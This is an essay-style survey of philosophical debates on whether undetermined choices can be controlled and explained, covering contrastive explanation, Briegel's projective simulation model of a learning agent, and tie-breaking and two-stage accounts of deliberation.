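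The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar reply in terms of probability. On this view, an agent's reasons explain her action if they raised its probability and caused it without determining it. Since this holds whichever option she takes, there will always be a contrastive explanation of why she took that option rather than another.

These explanations answer some questions but not others. A friend who wonders whether Ruth took vanilla because it was cheaper, or because she misread the label, learns something from hearing that her liking for vanilla moved her. But a friend who asks why that liking moved her, when her liking for chocolate could have done so, gets no answer. Hitchcock points out that whether an explanation is illuminating depends on what the person asking already knows. Learning that Ruth loves vanilla too will help someone who has heard only that she loves chocolate, but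 not someone who knows her entire mental history.

Shabo would object that Ruth's likings only set the odds, so there is no further fact about which of them moved her. But her liking for vanilla made her more likely to take vanilla, and her liking for chocolate made her less likely to. That difference is enough to make the first a reason for what she did and the second a reason against it.

An explanation can meet a definition of contrastive explanation without satisfying the critics. In *Contrastive explanations of free choices*, Pruss (2011) suggests that a fact explains why one thing happened rather than another if it explains why the first happened and the second did not, if it could not have explained the second, and if the two are incompatible. His candidate is the fact that the agent's reasons favoured the chosen act with *at least* a certain strength and the rejected act with *at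 most* a certain strength. Suppose that Ruth's liking for vanilla and her liking for chocolate both have a strength of five. Then her reasons favoured vanilla with a strength of at least five and chocolate with a strength of at most five, which by Pruss's standard explains why she took vanilla. But her reasons also favoured chocolate with a strength of at least five and vanilla with a strength of at most five. Both facts held before she chose, so whichever flavour she took, one of them would have explained it by that standard. Almeida and Bernstein would object, with some justification, that neither fact rules out either choice.

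### Which alternatives matter

Whether a reason explains a choice can depend on which alternative we compare it with. In a later chapter, *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Hitchcock gives the example of Adam, whose hunger may explain why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear. Similarly, Ruth's wish for something cold and sweet explains why she took ice cream rather than coffee, and her liking for vanilla explains why she took it rather than pistachio, which she can't stand. Her reasons don't explain why she took vanilla rather than chocolate, the only alternative considered so far.

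An undetermined act may therefore have many contrastive explanations and lack only one. Someone who thinks control requires a contrastive explanation has to say which alternatives count, since they can't all count. If the shop has two identical tubs of vanilla and Ruth's scoop comes from the left one, her preferences don't explain why it didn't come from the right one, but nobody would conclude that she had no control over which flavour she got.

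A better answer is that alternatives count only if the agent cares which one occurs. The demand is then weak for Ruth, who would have been as happy with chocolate, and strong for the businesswoman, who either helps a victim or walks past. This may be why the argument seems more convincing when it is about blame.

### Why determinism would not supply the contrast

Elzein grants the critics their strictest reading, on which a contrastive explanation must cite causes sufficient to establish both that the agent does one thing and that she doesn't do the other. On that reading, no undetermined choice has a contrastive explanation. Elzein then asks whether determined choices would do any better.

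Not every contrastive explanation is relevant to control. If someone tampers with Niyah's brain and forces her to choose a certain option, the tampering completely explains why she chose it rather than another, but it gives her no control. The critics therefore want an explanation in terms of the agent's reasons, motives, character or capacities. Determinism guarantees only that the complete physical state of the world settles the outcome, not that the agent's psychology does. Our psychological laws hold only if other things are equal. For example, if I want beer, I will order beer, other things being equal. But if I also want to stay sober, other things are not equal, and we can't use the law to predict what I will do.

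Elzein calls a decision non-trivial when the agent's reasons do not decisively favor one course. The term has nothing to do with importance, and she says that a choice between similarly appealing desserts can qualify. Ruth's choice does, if she hesitates at all. In a deterministic world, a tiny difference at her synapses might cause her to take vanilla. A neuroscientist who knew enough could then explain why she took vanilla rather than chocolate, but not by citing anything Ruth thinks or wants. Elzein compares such cases to the random number generators that programmers use to choose between paths. These generators usually work deterministically, yet their output is arbitrary from any point of view that matters to the user.

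A critic might reply that the neurons are Ruth's, so it's enough that they settle the matter. But an epileptic seizure is also activity in a person's own brain, and we distinguish it from action by how it relates to the person's psychology. The critic might instead say that wherever there is a physical difference, there is probably a psychological one. Elzein answers that the same mental state can occur in many physical forms, and that even a psychological difference may be irrelevant to control. Natalia, for example, has to choose between two equally good job candidates. One is wearing a blue shirt, and because she saw something pleasant of that colour earlier in the day, she feels slightly warmer towards that candidate without knowing it. The shirt explains her choice, but she would have had just as much control without it.

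Elzein concludes that people who demand contrast must either drop the demand or accept that nobody is responsible for a hard decision, even if determinism is true. This does not prove that Ruth has control, since someone who doubts that anyone ever has control could accept every step of the argument. But it does remove the demand's main attraction for people who wanted to show that agency is compatible with determinism but not with indeterminism.

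Elzein doesn't fully answer one reply. A critic could drop the demand for an explanation and insist only that something in the agent must fix the outcome, whether or not it makes sense of that outcome. This is close to Pereboom's requirement that the agent settle the matter, and Elzein sets arguments of that type aside.

### A reason for a reason

Anton (2025), in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, thinks the demand rests on a mistake about what reasons do. She is not a libertarian but defends libertarians against the charge that undetermined acts are random. She calls a reason an "enough-reason" if an agent could act on it, given the situation and the laws of nature, but it doesn't guarantee that she will. Ruth has an enough-reason to take vanilla and another to take chocolate.

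In Anton's main example, Gwen's uncle is on life support. Kidnappers will kill her daughter unless Gwen pays them by morning, and she can get the money only if her uncle is declared dead in time. Her son needs the uncle's heart, but he is abroad and cannot reach the hospital for more than a day, so saving him would mean waiting. She ends the life support and saves her daughter. If a relative asks why, Gwen can explain about the ransom, and the relative will understand without being told that she could not have saved her son. A relative who then asked why she acted on that reason, when she had an equally good reason to wait, would be asking for a reason for acting on a reason. Anton calls this demand the reason-reason fallacy. If a reason could explain an action only with the support of a further reason, that further reason would need support too, and no reason could ever explain an action.

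This is a good reply to anyone who says that Ruth's liking for vanilla explains nothing unless something else explains why she acted on it. Anton's other argument, about the meaning of "rather than", is weaker. She suggests that doing one thing rather than another is just doing the one and not doing the other. On this view, Gwen's reason explains why she ended the life support, and her ending it explains why she did not keep her uncle alive, since it made that impossible. But by this reasoning, if Adam could eat only one fruit, his hunger would explain why he ate the apple rather than the pear. It would explain why he ate the apple, and his eating the apple would explain why he did not eat the pear. Hunger plainly does not explain that contrast, so "rather than" must mean more than "and not".

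The critics also need not be asking for a reason. Mele lists capacities and moral character among the things that might account for the difference between the two Joes. *Beyond Rationalism* asks why we should expect reasons to answer a contrastive question. When an agent's reasons don't single out one option as best, some other psychological force or tendency might lead her to a choice. For instance, Ruth might tend to reach for the nearer tub. That would explain why she took vanilla rather than chocolate, though she would never give it as her reason.

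But it would not give her more control. If she reached for the nearer tub without noticing, its position affected her as the blue shirt affected Natalia. This suggests a general difficulty for the demand. If a reason settled her choice, her reasons were not equal after all. If something else settled it, that explains her choice but usually adds nothing to her control. The most promising exception is a tendency that she gave herself. Mele has suggested that agents can shape their own probabilities in this way through their past actions.

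### Explanation, control and the missing contrast

An act can have a plain explanation even when it has no contrastive one. None of the critics gives a good reason to deny that Ruth took vanilla because she likes it, and Almeida and Bernstein say that we know why John did what he did. Ruth's liking vanilla also explains why she took it this time, which a fact about how often she takes it would not do. Anyone who attributes only the tendency to Ruth, and not the act, must therefore explain why her reason accounts for this act without making it hers.

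Whether Ruth has control over her choice depends on what control is. If it means doing something for a reason while being able to do something else for a different reason, she has it. If it requires her reasons to determine which of the two flavours she takes, she lacks it, but so does anyone in a deterministic world whose reasons are equally balanced. The argument from missing contrast does not show that we need the second kind of control. Pereboom and Shabo argue for something like it on the grounds that agents must settle or guide what they do, but their arguments need support from something other than the logic of explanation.

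Explaining why a person's hand moved one way rather than another is not enough to show that she moved it. Suppose a spasm had carried Ruth's hand to the vanilla. A neurologist with enough information might be able to say exactly why it went there rather than to the chocolate, but taking the vanilla would still not be something Ruth did.

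## A learning agent whose every step is random

A spasm can have a complete explanation without being something the agent does. So anyone who thinks an undetermined act can belong to an agent needs to say what kind of process produces the act. Hans Briegel and his colleagues have described one such process in mathematical detail. In their model, projective simulation, an agent reaches every action by a random walk through its memory, and past rewards set the probabilities of the walk.

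Briegel and De las Cuevas (2012) introduced the model in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* as a learning scheme for robots and other artificial agents. According to *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, researchers have since applied it to robot skills, animal swarms and the control of quantum systems. Müller and Briegel turn to it for a clear case of an agent whose acts are undetermined and still its own, because one possible case is enough to show that agency and indeterminism are compatible.

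Chance drives the whole process in Müller and Briegel's agent, as it does in Einstein's explanation of why small particles jitter in a liquid. Taking the chance out would not leave a simpler deterministic agent. Müller and Briegel think Kane and Mele, by contrast, add chance to a largely deterministic agent.

### Memory as a network of clips

The agent's memory is a network of clips, short fragments of experience joined by connections of different strengths. A clip may contain a percept (something the agent perceived), an action, or a brief sequence of both. When the agent perceives something, this excites one clip, which excites one of its neighbours, and so on. This walk through the network continues until it reaches a clip that triggers a movement, at which point it "couples out" of memory.

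The agent can therefore recall an action without performing it. Briegel and De las Cuevas contrast the agent with the sea slug *Aplysia*, whose behaviour is largely reflexive. Learning changes the slug's reflex circuit, but a stimulus still leads straight to a movement. They think that more complex behaviour requires a memory that an animal can consult without immediately moving.

In the basic model, one clip excites another, and no part of the agent surveys the clips, compares them or works out averages. The agent does not predict the result of each option and pick the best, although the word "simulation" may suggest that it does.

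The probability of each step depends on the strengths of the connections. Let *h*(*c*, *c′*) be the strength of the connection from clip *c* to clip *c′*. When *c* is active, the probability that *c′* comes next is this strength divided by the total strength of all the connections that lead out of *c*:

*p*(*c′* | *c*) = *h*(*c*, *c′*) / Σ *h*(*c*, *c″*)

The sum runs over every clip *c″* that *c* can excite. If a clip has two outgoing connections with strengths 2 and 1, the walk follows the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

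In the basic model all strengths start at 1, so an untrained agent favours no action over any other. After each action the agent receives a reward or gets nothing, and every strength changes by the same rule:

new *h* = *h* − γ(*h* − 1) + λ

Here λ is the size of the reward, which the rule adds only to connections that the walk has just used. The forgetting rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly every strength returns towards 1. If γ is 0.1, for example, a connection with a strength of 11 falls to 10 after one round without a reward.

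The strengths contain more information than the probabilities. An agent with strengths of 2 and 1 behaves, for the moment, exactly like an agent with strengths of 20 and 10, but the second agent has had more training and is harder to change. If there is no forgetting, a further reward of 1 for the favoured action raises that action's probability from 2/3 to 3/4 in the first agent and only to about 0.68 in the second.

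Briegel and De las Cuevas tried the scheme in a simple computer game. A defender guards a row of doors against an attacker, who shows an arrow before moving left or right. The defender can tell the two arrows apart but does not know what they mean, so at first it blocks the correct door only half the time. Defenders that forgot nothing came close to blocking every attack. After 250 rounds the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows. Defenders that forgot more quickly adapted sooner, but they never became as reliable as those that forgot more slowly. Briegel and De las Cuevas also derive an approximate formula, which gives a defender with a forgetting rate of 1/50 a long-run success rate of about 96 per cent.

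In a more refined version, the agent can think again before it acts. Each connection from a percept to an action has a tag that records whether the action earned a reward last time. If the walk reaches an action without a good tag, it returns to the percept and starts again, up to a fixed number of tries *R*. Suppose one walk reaches the right action with probability *p*, and this action has a good tag. The agent then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*. If *p* is 0.7, a second try raises the chance of success to 0.91.

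### How new clips arise

The network can also gain new clips, for example through perception. In another round of the game, the attacker first used red arrows and then switched to blue ones. A defender with no connections between red and blue arrows had to learn the blue ones from scratch. Briegel and De las Cuevas gave other defenders connections between arrows of the same shape, so that a walk starting at a blue arrow could pass to the matching red one and follow a connection that training had already strengthened. These defenders learned faster. But when the connections between arrows grew too strong, the walk could go back and forth between red and blue for so long that the defender reached the door too late.

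New clips can also form from old ones. In a two-dimensional version of the game, the defender has learned to move left, right, up and down, and the attacker begins to move diagonally, up and to the right. The defender earns a reward of 1 for moving up or right and would earn 4 for moving diagonally, but it has no clip for the diagonal move. Once its connections from the new arrow to "up" and "right" have both grown past a threshold, the model merges the two clips into one that runs both motors together. The defender tries the new move, receives the larger reward and gradually comes to prefer that move. The rules for merging exclude some pairs, such as "left" and "right".

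Briegel connected this kind of novelty with freedom in *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom* (2012). In the preprint, *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, he grants that acting randomly is not the same as acting freely, and that an agent gains nothing by exchanging a deterministic program for a random one. An agent that only replayed its past would repeat old patterns, but thoroughly scrambling its memory would destroy what it had learned. Briegel thinks chance helps when it produces variations on experience that has already proved useful. The diagonal move fits this description only in part, because a fixed threshold governed the merging, and chance came in through the earlier walks that had strengthened the two connections.

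### The cat at the desk

Müller and Briegel describe a cat that may jump onto a sunny desk or walk away. Three memories, which they call "considerations", connect what the cat sees to what it does. The sight of the desk always excites the memory of a sunny patch's warmth first. That memory leads either to jumping or to a second memory, of the attention the cat got when it disturbed its owner's typing. The second leads either to jumping or to a third, of the owner brushing the cat off the desk. The third leads either to walking away or back to the memory of warmth. The two connections from each memory have equal strength.

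These are the six shortest paths:

| Path from the sight of the desk | Steps | Probability | What the cat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| warmth → jump | 2 | 1/2 | jumps |
| warmth → attention → jump | 3 | 1/4 | jumps |
| warmth → attention → brushed off → walk away | 4 | 1/8 | walks away |
| warmth → attention → brushed off → warmth → jump | 5 | 1/16 | jumps |
| warmth → attention → brushed off → warmth → attention → jump | 6 | 1/32 | jumps |
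| warmth → attention → brushed off → warmth → attention → brushed off → walk away | 7 | 1/64 | walks away |

The cat can keep returning to the warmth, so there is no longest path, but we can find the overall probabilities without adding up every path. Each time the warmth becomes active, the cat has a 3/4 chance of jumping before it returns there, a 1/8 chance of walking away and a 1/8 chance of returning. Returning puts it in the same position as before, so overall jumping is six times as likely as walking away, which gives probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7.

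The cat takes three steps on average before it acts, about 2.76 when it jumps and about 4.43 when it walks away. Walking away takes longer because the cat has to pass through all three memories before it can leave. Müller and Briegel take this difference to illustrate that jumping or walking away is an extended process in the model, with no single instant of decision.

Müller and Briegel say that rewards would change these probabilities but do not work through a case, so the example here is not theirs. Suppose all the strengths start at 1 and there is no forgetting. The cat jumps straight from the memory of warmth, and its owner strokes it, which counts as a reward of 1. The connection from warmth to jumping now has a strength of 2, while the connection from warmth to attention stays at 1. The probability of the direct route rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the overall probability of jumping rises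 from 6/7 to 10/11, or from about 86 to 91 per cent. After ten such rewards the overall probability would be 46/47, so a cat that was fairly unpredictable at first would have acquired a firm habit.

The effect of the reward depends on which memories led to the jump, as well as on the jump itself. Suppose instead that the untrained cat had jumped after remembering both the warmth and the attention. The same reward would then have strengthened the connection from warmth to attention and the one from attention to jumping, and the overall probability of jumping would have risen only to 7/8. An observer would have seen the same desk, jump and stroking in both cases, but the two cats would differ in how likely they were to jump the next day.

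### Four criteria for free agency

Müller and Briegel test the model against the same four criteria they use to define an agent's act: causal influence, non-rigidity, flexibility with adaptivity, and sensibility (making sense for the agent itself). They call the capacity for such acts "free agency".

The model easily meets the first two conditions. The walk is a causal process that ends in a movement, so the agent makes a difference to what happens. Its behaviour is not rigid, because the same percept and the same state of memory can lead to different actions.

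A lottery machine would also meet these two criteria, so the third must distinguish the agent from such a machine. Müller and Briegel apply it on two timescales. Within a single walk, the agent passes through memories connected with its situation instead of moving arbitrarily. Over many walks, it adapts, as rewards strengthen some connections and new clips give it new options. It may adapt so well that it nearly always does the same thing in a given situation. Müller and Briegel see no conflict with the second criterion, because an agent needs only the capacity to vary its behaviour. They compare such an agent to a person of firm character, whose reliability grew out of earlier actions that were not rigid.

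They propose a condition for sensibility that they consider sufficient, though perhaps not necessary. They count an agent that meets the other criteria as free if it acts on considerations of its own and reorganises them in a meaningful way over time. They argue that each walk makes sense in light of the agent's past, because the agent's own experience shaped the network. Each walk also contributes to the agent's future, because the feedback that follows changes the network.

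This is the least secure part of their case. The first three criteria follow from the mechanism, but the fourth also depends on what the clips mean. Müller and Briegel assigned the contents of the cat's three clips by hand. If we relabelled the memory of being brushed off as a memory of rain, every probability would stay the same, but the explanation of why the cat walked away would change. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, which develops the model further, allows designers to assign a clip's meaning from the start or the agent to build it up through experience. The argument for sensibility is better when the agent builds up the meaning itself, because the meaning is then less arbitrary.

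Even then, something has to count as good or bad for the agent. Food and warmth matter to a cat whatever anyone thinks of them, whereas the defender of the doors gets a reward for blocking attackers because a programmer decided it should.

Other accounts of agency are much less demanding. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, count any system as an agent if it organises information about its surroundings and uses the result in later interactions. They regard Briegel's account as close to their own but more demanding, because it relies on memory and experience. On their account, a single electron could in principle be an agent. An account this broad does little to distinguish what a cat does from what merely happens in its body, so Müller and Briegel's stricter requirements are an advantage here.

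Müller and Briegel do not use the word "considerations" to imply that the agent is conscious of its memories or reflects on them. They do not claim that projective simulation accurately describes human psychology, the brain, or even a real cat's deliberation, and they do not offer a theory of free will or moral responsibility. Briegel also denies that he has explained consciousness or conscious choice. None of this weakens the argument for compatibility, which needs only a possible agent. The argument can succeed even if no cat has ever thought this way, provided that a creature that did would be an agent.

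### Rerunning the cat

If God repeatedly returned the universe to the moment when the untrained cat saw the sunny desk, the proportion of reruns in which it jumped would settle at about six in seven. Müller and Briegel accept that van Inwagen's reruns would produce such a figure, so they have to deny that an act with a fixed probability is a mere matter of chance.

They quickly dismiss a loose form of the objection, that whatever is due to chance is not due to the agent. This treats chance as if it were another agent that could be responsible instead of the cat. "Due to chance" is only a misleading way of repeating that nothing determined the event.

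Their main reply is that the replay argument leaves out most of the agent. In that argument, everything between the starting situation and the final action counts as one chance event. But the cat has an inner structure in which a process with several steps takes place. If the cat walks away after four steps, it has remembered the warmth, the attention and the brushing off, in that order, and the last of these memories explains why it left.

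Müller and Briegel concede that individual steps, such as the one from the memory of attention to the memory of being brushed off, have no contrastive explanation. A step's probability doesn't provide one, since even a very improbable step can occur. They maintain that each step still has a role in the cat's history. Earlier experience gave the connection between the two memories its strength, and the outcome of this walk may change that strength for the next one.

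They also question whether the idea of a replay makes sense for a real agent, which constantly interacts with its surroundings. A cosmic ray might strike the cat during one rerun and change the probabilities in its memory. The 6/7 in the example applies only if nothing disturbs the cat, and we can't give such a figure for a real cat unless we also specify the state of everything around it.

This seems to be their weakest reply. In van Inwagen's story, God does restore the whole universe, including cosmic rays. If a ray might or might not arrive afterwards, that adds one more undetermined event to the reruns. The proportion would then depend on both the cat and its surroundings, but it could still settle. Müller and Briegel do not rely on this reply, and the argument from the cat's inner structure does not need it.

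### The view from outside

A critic can grant that the cat has an inner structure and still reduce its behavior to a table of probabilities. To find the probability of a jump, we multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in a jump and add the results, which gives 6/7. Doing the same for every percept and action gives the full table, which reinforcement learning researchers call the agent's policy. Briegel and De las Cuevas call the policy an external view of the agent, and contrast it with an internal description that explains how memory gives rise to the policy. The critic will say that the policy is all we need, and that a cat with a 6/7 chance of jumping is no more the author of its jumps than a loaded die is of its sixes.

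Müller and Briegel agree that we can describe a simple agent in this way, but they deny that the description captures how the agent acts. The cat doesn't calculate that it should jump with a probability of 6/7 and then choose at random, and no single random step takes it from seeing the desk to jumping. The table also leaves out how the cat came to have these probabilities and how new clips might change them. So even if the cat were equally likely to jump and to walk away, Müller and Briegel would reject the comparison with a coin toss, because a coin toss involves no memories and leaves nothing for feedback to act on.

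The two cats that jumped by different routes support the view that the route through memory is more than a story we add to the policy. They had the same policy and did the same thing for the same reward, but one ended up with a 10/11 probability of jumping and the other with 7/8. To explain the difference, we have to know which memories came up on the way.

But not every agent of this type has a route through intermediate clips. In the simplest version that Briegel and De las Cuevas describe, the clip for an arrow leads directly to the clip for a movement. The whole walk is one random jump from percept to action, and the probability of that jump is the policy. The agent's internal description adds only the strengths, which can differ between agents with the same policy, since strengths of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 20 and 10. For such an agent, the reply to the critic has to rest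 entirely on its learning history, and philosophers dispute whether that is enough.

The critic can also apply the replay argument to the individual steps in the cat's thinking. Suppose God reruns events from the moment the memory of being brushed off becomes active. In half of the reruns the cat walks away at once, and in the other half it goes back to thinking about the warmth. Dividing one large chance event into several small ones has not given the cat any more influence over how each one turns out. Moore could add that nobody controls this process, just as nobody controls the calcium channels in a neuron.

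Müller and Briegel's best answer is that the walk is the cat's own deliberation, so the cat does not need to steer it. Anyone who demands steering assumes an agent separate from the process, who either controls it or is subject to it, but Müller and Briegel's model contains no such agent. They say that chance is part of how the cat remembers and comes to act, rather than an outside force that disturbs an already complete agent.

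This case makes van Inwagen's crucial premise hard to believe, though it does not refute it. A creature that remembers a bad experience and leaves because of it seems to be doing something. Someone who insists that an agent must settle each outcome will not be persuaded, but they can no longer say that when an act is undetermined, only chance comes between the situation and the act.

### When there is no single path

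The reply depends on there being a fact about which memories the cat went through, and in the ordinary model there is one. FEPS describes the agent's deliberation as a traceable random walk, and anyone who ran the program could record the path. It is less clear whether there is such a fact in quantum versions of the model. Müller and Briegel mention these versions as a reason to prefer real indeterminism to a computer's deterministic imitation of randomness.

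In an ordinary random walk, the probability of getting from one clip to another in two steps is the sum of the probabilities of the different routes. In a quantum walk, each route has an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex. We add the amplitudes, then square the size of the total to get the probability. Suppose two routes have amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2. Either route alone would give a probability of 1/4, but together they give zero. We cannot explain this by saying that the walk took one route or the other with some probability.

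In *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes*, Fankhauser, Fiderer and Briegel (2026) look for a way to recover something like a path. One option is to let each step depend only on the one before it but allow negative numbers in the rule for moving between configurations, though the probabilities of the configurations themselves never become negative. The other is to keep every number positive and let a step depend on more of the past, in general all of it. This second option again gives the agent a kind of deliberation history.

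However, we choose the configurations in such a history to represent the quantum process, and nobody measures them along the way. A different choice gives a different kind of description. The statement that a quantum cat walked away because it remembered being brushed off might therefore be true only relative to one way of describing its memory. This does not count against the ordinary model, on which Müller and Briegel base their argument, but it means they cannot assume that the same reply will work for every agent that uses chance.

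### The alternative to acting is usually more thought

Müller and Briegel (2016), in *Stochastic libertarianism*, argue that the replay argument goes wrong because it neglects time. In the cat's network, jumping and walking away never compete at a single moment, though we tend to picture them that way when we imagine the cat doing one in one rerun and the other in another. While the memory of attention is active, the cat may jump. If it doesn't, it will remember being brushed off, and it may walk away only after that. The immediate alternative to an action is normally further deliberation. The cat may even jump a little later, as people do when they take a while to get themselves to do something.

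In this model, continuing to deliberate is usually part of the random process that leads to an act, not a further act. Müller and Briegel distinguish it from deliberately stopping to reconsider, as when a person about to send an angry message makes themselves think again. Reconsidering in this way is itself an act and would need its own random walk.

The point about time bears on Mele's comparison between two worlds in which Joe has exactly the same past up to the moment of decision. If Joe were like the cat, two worlds in which he acts differently would usually have diverged a little earlier, when different considerations came to mind. Each act would then follow from a consideration that made sense of it.

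It has less force against the reruns themselves. Van Inwagen starts them a minute before Alice speaks, and his count doesn't depend on whether she speaks early or late. Likewise, the cat jumps in six-sevenths of the reruns however long it takes. The separation between jumping and walking away also depends on the network being so small. As Müller and Briegel point out, if a connection led straight from the sight of the desk to the memory of being brushed off, the cat could either jump or walk away after two steps. The two actions would still follow from different memories, but they would be possible at the same step.

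Müller and Briegel's model partly explains why Ruth took vanilla rather than chocolate. Her liking for vanilla came to mind and led to the act before her liking for chocolate did. Hitchcock similarly suggests that only one of the two likings was active in producing her choice, and the model adds an account of what being active might consist in. If her friend then asks why vanilla came to mind first, Müller and Briegel can describe how her past made that more or less likely, but they cannot say why it happened this time.

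## Where chance enters a decision and what the agent controls

In Müller and Briegel's cat, chance determines every step of the walk through memory. Other philosophers and scientists limit chance to a smaller role, such as breaking ties or generating options, and hold that the agent acts by controlling the rest of the decision.

### Ties and delegated choices

A hungry donkey midway between two equal piles of hay would starve if it could act only on a preference. The example is named after Jean Buridan, but *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) reports that al-Ghazali had already described a man between two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that choice must include a power to differentiate between similar things. Leibniz denied that such ties exist, because he thought small, unnoticed perceptions always incline us toward one option.

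In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used "picking" for selection without a preference and "choosing" for selection with one. They thought picking was common. Pettigrew explains in his review of *Normal Rationality* that a person can pick between options that differ, as long as the differences do not affect the options' value to her or she does not know about them. People also make decisions about how to decide. A shopper might adopt a rule of always taking the left-hand can of soup because she does not care which can she gets, so following the rule does not show that she prefers left-hand cans.

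Champagne treats picking as a power of the will and criticises attempts to explain it away. Jon Elster, for example, suggested that one option may be more noticeable. Champagne replies that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. But sunlight on one pile of hay could draw the donkey to it without making the donkey prefer that pile. Noise in the donkey's nervous system could break the tie in the same way, and then we would not need a special power to explain why it eats.

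In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett imagines that a random factor in our nervous systems settles some details of what we do. When a shopper who wants tomato soup faces several hundred identical cans, this factor determines which one she reaches for. Her behaviour would still make sense, because she wanted a can of that soup and took one. Chance could also settle the exact timing and style of almost everything we do. Dennett concludes that Hobart was wrong to think that free will requires determinism.

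In another of Dennett's examples, the chance is outside the agent. Someone answers simple questions, such as whether fish swim, on a box with "yes" and "no" buttons and "yes" and "no" pedals. Once a minute, a device containing radium randomly sets a display to tell the person to use either the buttons or the pedals. Even a physicist who knew everything about the person could not predict whether a finger or a foot would move, but anyone who knew that the person wanted the reward for correct answers could predict that the answer would be "yes". Because the display tells the person which to use, the random event also gives them a reason to use one limb and not the other, unlike noise that sends a shopper's hand towards one of many identical cans.

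In a comment on Philip Goff's *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, a reader describes a person who plans to eat a muffin if a Geiger counter beeps within a minute and to put it in the fridge otherwise. The reader says that this person is not making the choice. The person has chosen a procedure and not an outcome, but when the counter beeps, they still have to eat the muffin, and they could refuse. If they eat it, they are carrying out their own plan, so the eating is something they do. The only thing outside their control is whether the counter beeps.

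The case would be different if the counter controlled a trapdoor that dropped the muffin into a bin. The person would act by setting up the device, and losing the muffin would be a consequence of that act, but the person would do nothing when the trapdoor opened. Delegating a decision therefore leads to a further act only if the agent still has to carry out the result.

We can also criticise people for how they leave decisions to chance. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who always chooses at random between options they cannot compare may lose money. Suppose a woman cannot say whether she would rather have a watch or a painting, and adding £10 to the watch does not help her decide. She starts with the watch and £10. She tosses a coin to decide whether to exchange them for the painting, and later tosses another to decide whether to exchange the painting for the watch alone.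 If both tosses favour the exchange, she ends up £10 poorer, although she never accepted an offer that seemed worse than what she had. We can criticise her decision to rely on the coins even though she could not control how they landed.

In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from tossing a coin. Someone who tosses a coin has decided to let chance settle the matter. Dennett's shopper has made no such decision and may not know that chance plays any part.

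In Benjamin Libet's experiments, participants agreed to move a hand whenever they felt the urge. Electrical activity in their brains began to build up several hundred milliseconds before they reported the urge, which sceptics about free will took as evidence that the brain decides before the person does. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) and his co-author, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, argue that the participants made the real decision when they agreed to take part. On their account, the exact timing of the movement didn't matter, so participants let noise accumulate in circuits that normally accumulate evidence, until it reached the threshold for a movement. As support, they note that the build-up does not appear when participants care about the outcome. If they are right, moving the hand was something the participants did, but chance determined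 exactly when they did it.

### Chance suggests and the agent selects

Dennett admits that random tie-breaking will not satisfy libertarians. Being free to choose between two cans of soup is not much use if you are not free to choose between buying one and stealing it. He therefore suggests that chance could come earlier, in a partly random process that brings considerations to mind. The agent then dismisses some as irrelevant and weighs the rest.

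Jones has job offers from Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and because of them she accepts the job at Swarthmore. After telephoning to accept, she thinks of a seventh that would have led her to choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether the seventh would occur to her in time, nobody could have predicted her decision, even with complete knowledge of her beliefs and preferences. But either decision would have made sense given what she had thought of when she made it.

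Dennett argues that chance can sensibly enter an important decision only by affecting which considerations occur to the agent. He calls it "insane" to hope that chance would intervene after the agent had worked out what was best. People have limited time to decide, so a partly random search may be more efficient than trying to consider everything. A moral education could make some considerations more likely to occur to a person without guaranteeing that they will. The person also decides when to stop thinking, knowing that they may have missed something.

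Dennett thinks the model explains why we feel that our decisions are our own. A pupil who proves a geometry theorem can claim the proof as their own work in a stronger sense than a pupil who completes a long division can claim the answer, even if thousands of others have found the same proof. Dennett takes from the poet Paul Valéry the idea that invention consists in recognising which of the combinations that turn up are valuable.

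The biologist Martin Heisenberg proposed something similar for animals in a 2009 essay in *Nature*, which The Information Philosopher quotes. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims forward when its flagellum rotates one way and tumbles when it rotates the other way, ending up facing in a random direction. Its sensory receptors influence this alternation, so it tends to find food. Heisenberg thinks animals' brains carry out a kind of random walk among possible actions, preparing some, discarding others and evaluating their likely consequences.

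Random variation followed by selection can lead a bacterium to food even though it has no reasons for what it does. Jones's decision is hers because she judges the considerations by what she values, which the bacterium does not do.

Agents may also be able to adjust how much chance affects their thinking. According to Potter and Mitchell, when an animal's actions keep failing to achieve its goals, cells in the brainstem release norepinephrine. This allows noise to shake networks in the cortex out of their established patterns, so the animal considers a wider range of options. They say the agent can "decide" to draw on this randomness. That word seems too strong for a chemical reset, but the amount of randomness does depend on how well the agent is doing by its own standards.

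McCall and Lowe (2005), in *Indeterminist Free Will*, deny that a chance event early in deliberation can help. Suppose that a random event at the start of deliberation gives van Inwagen's Alice a good reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If she follows that reason, then by the replay argument her choice was due to chance. If she does not, it is random whether she chose for a reason at all. They say that more such events would not change the result.

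Jones's case has the feature they object to, since she would go to Chicago in exactly the reruns where the seventh consideration occurred to her in time. But they assume that an act that depends on a chance event is itself merely a matter of chance. The seventh consideration could affect what Jones did only because she thought it important, and someone with different values would have dismissed it.

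A two-stage model has a different limitation, which is that it gives the agent a clear role only when the considerations support one option. Once the considerations have come to mind, a reasonable agent does what they support, and no further chance is involved. If they are evenly balanced, as they were for Ruth at the ice cream counter, the agent has no basis for choosing.

### Chance throughout the deliberation

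McCall and Lowe place chance throughout the process of deciding. They borrow Kane's example of Jane, who is deciding between holidays in Hawaii and Colorado. She prefers surfing to rafting and is about to choose Hawaii when she sees a spectacular photograph of the Grand Canyon. She then leans towards Colorado, until she finds that a beach house would cost less than two weeks of trail riding. In the end she chooses Hawaii, and she could explain each change of mind to a friend.

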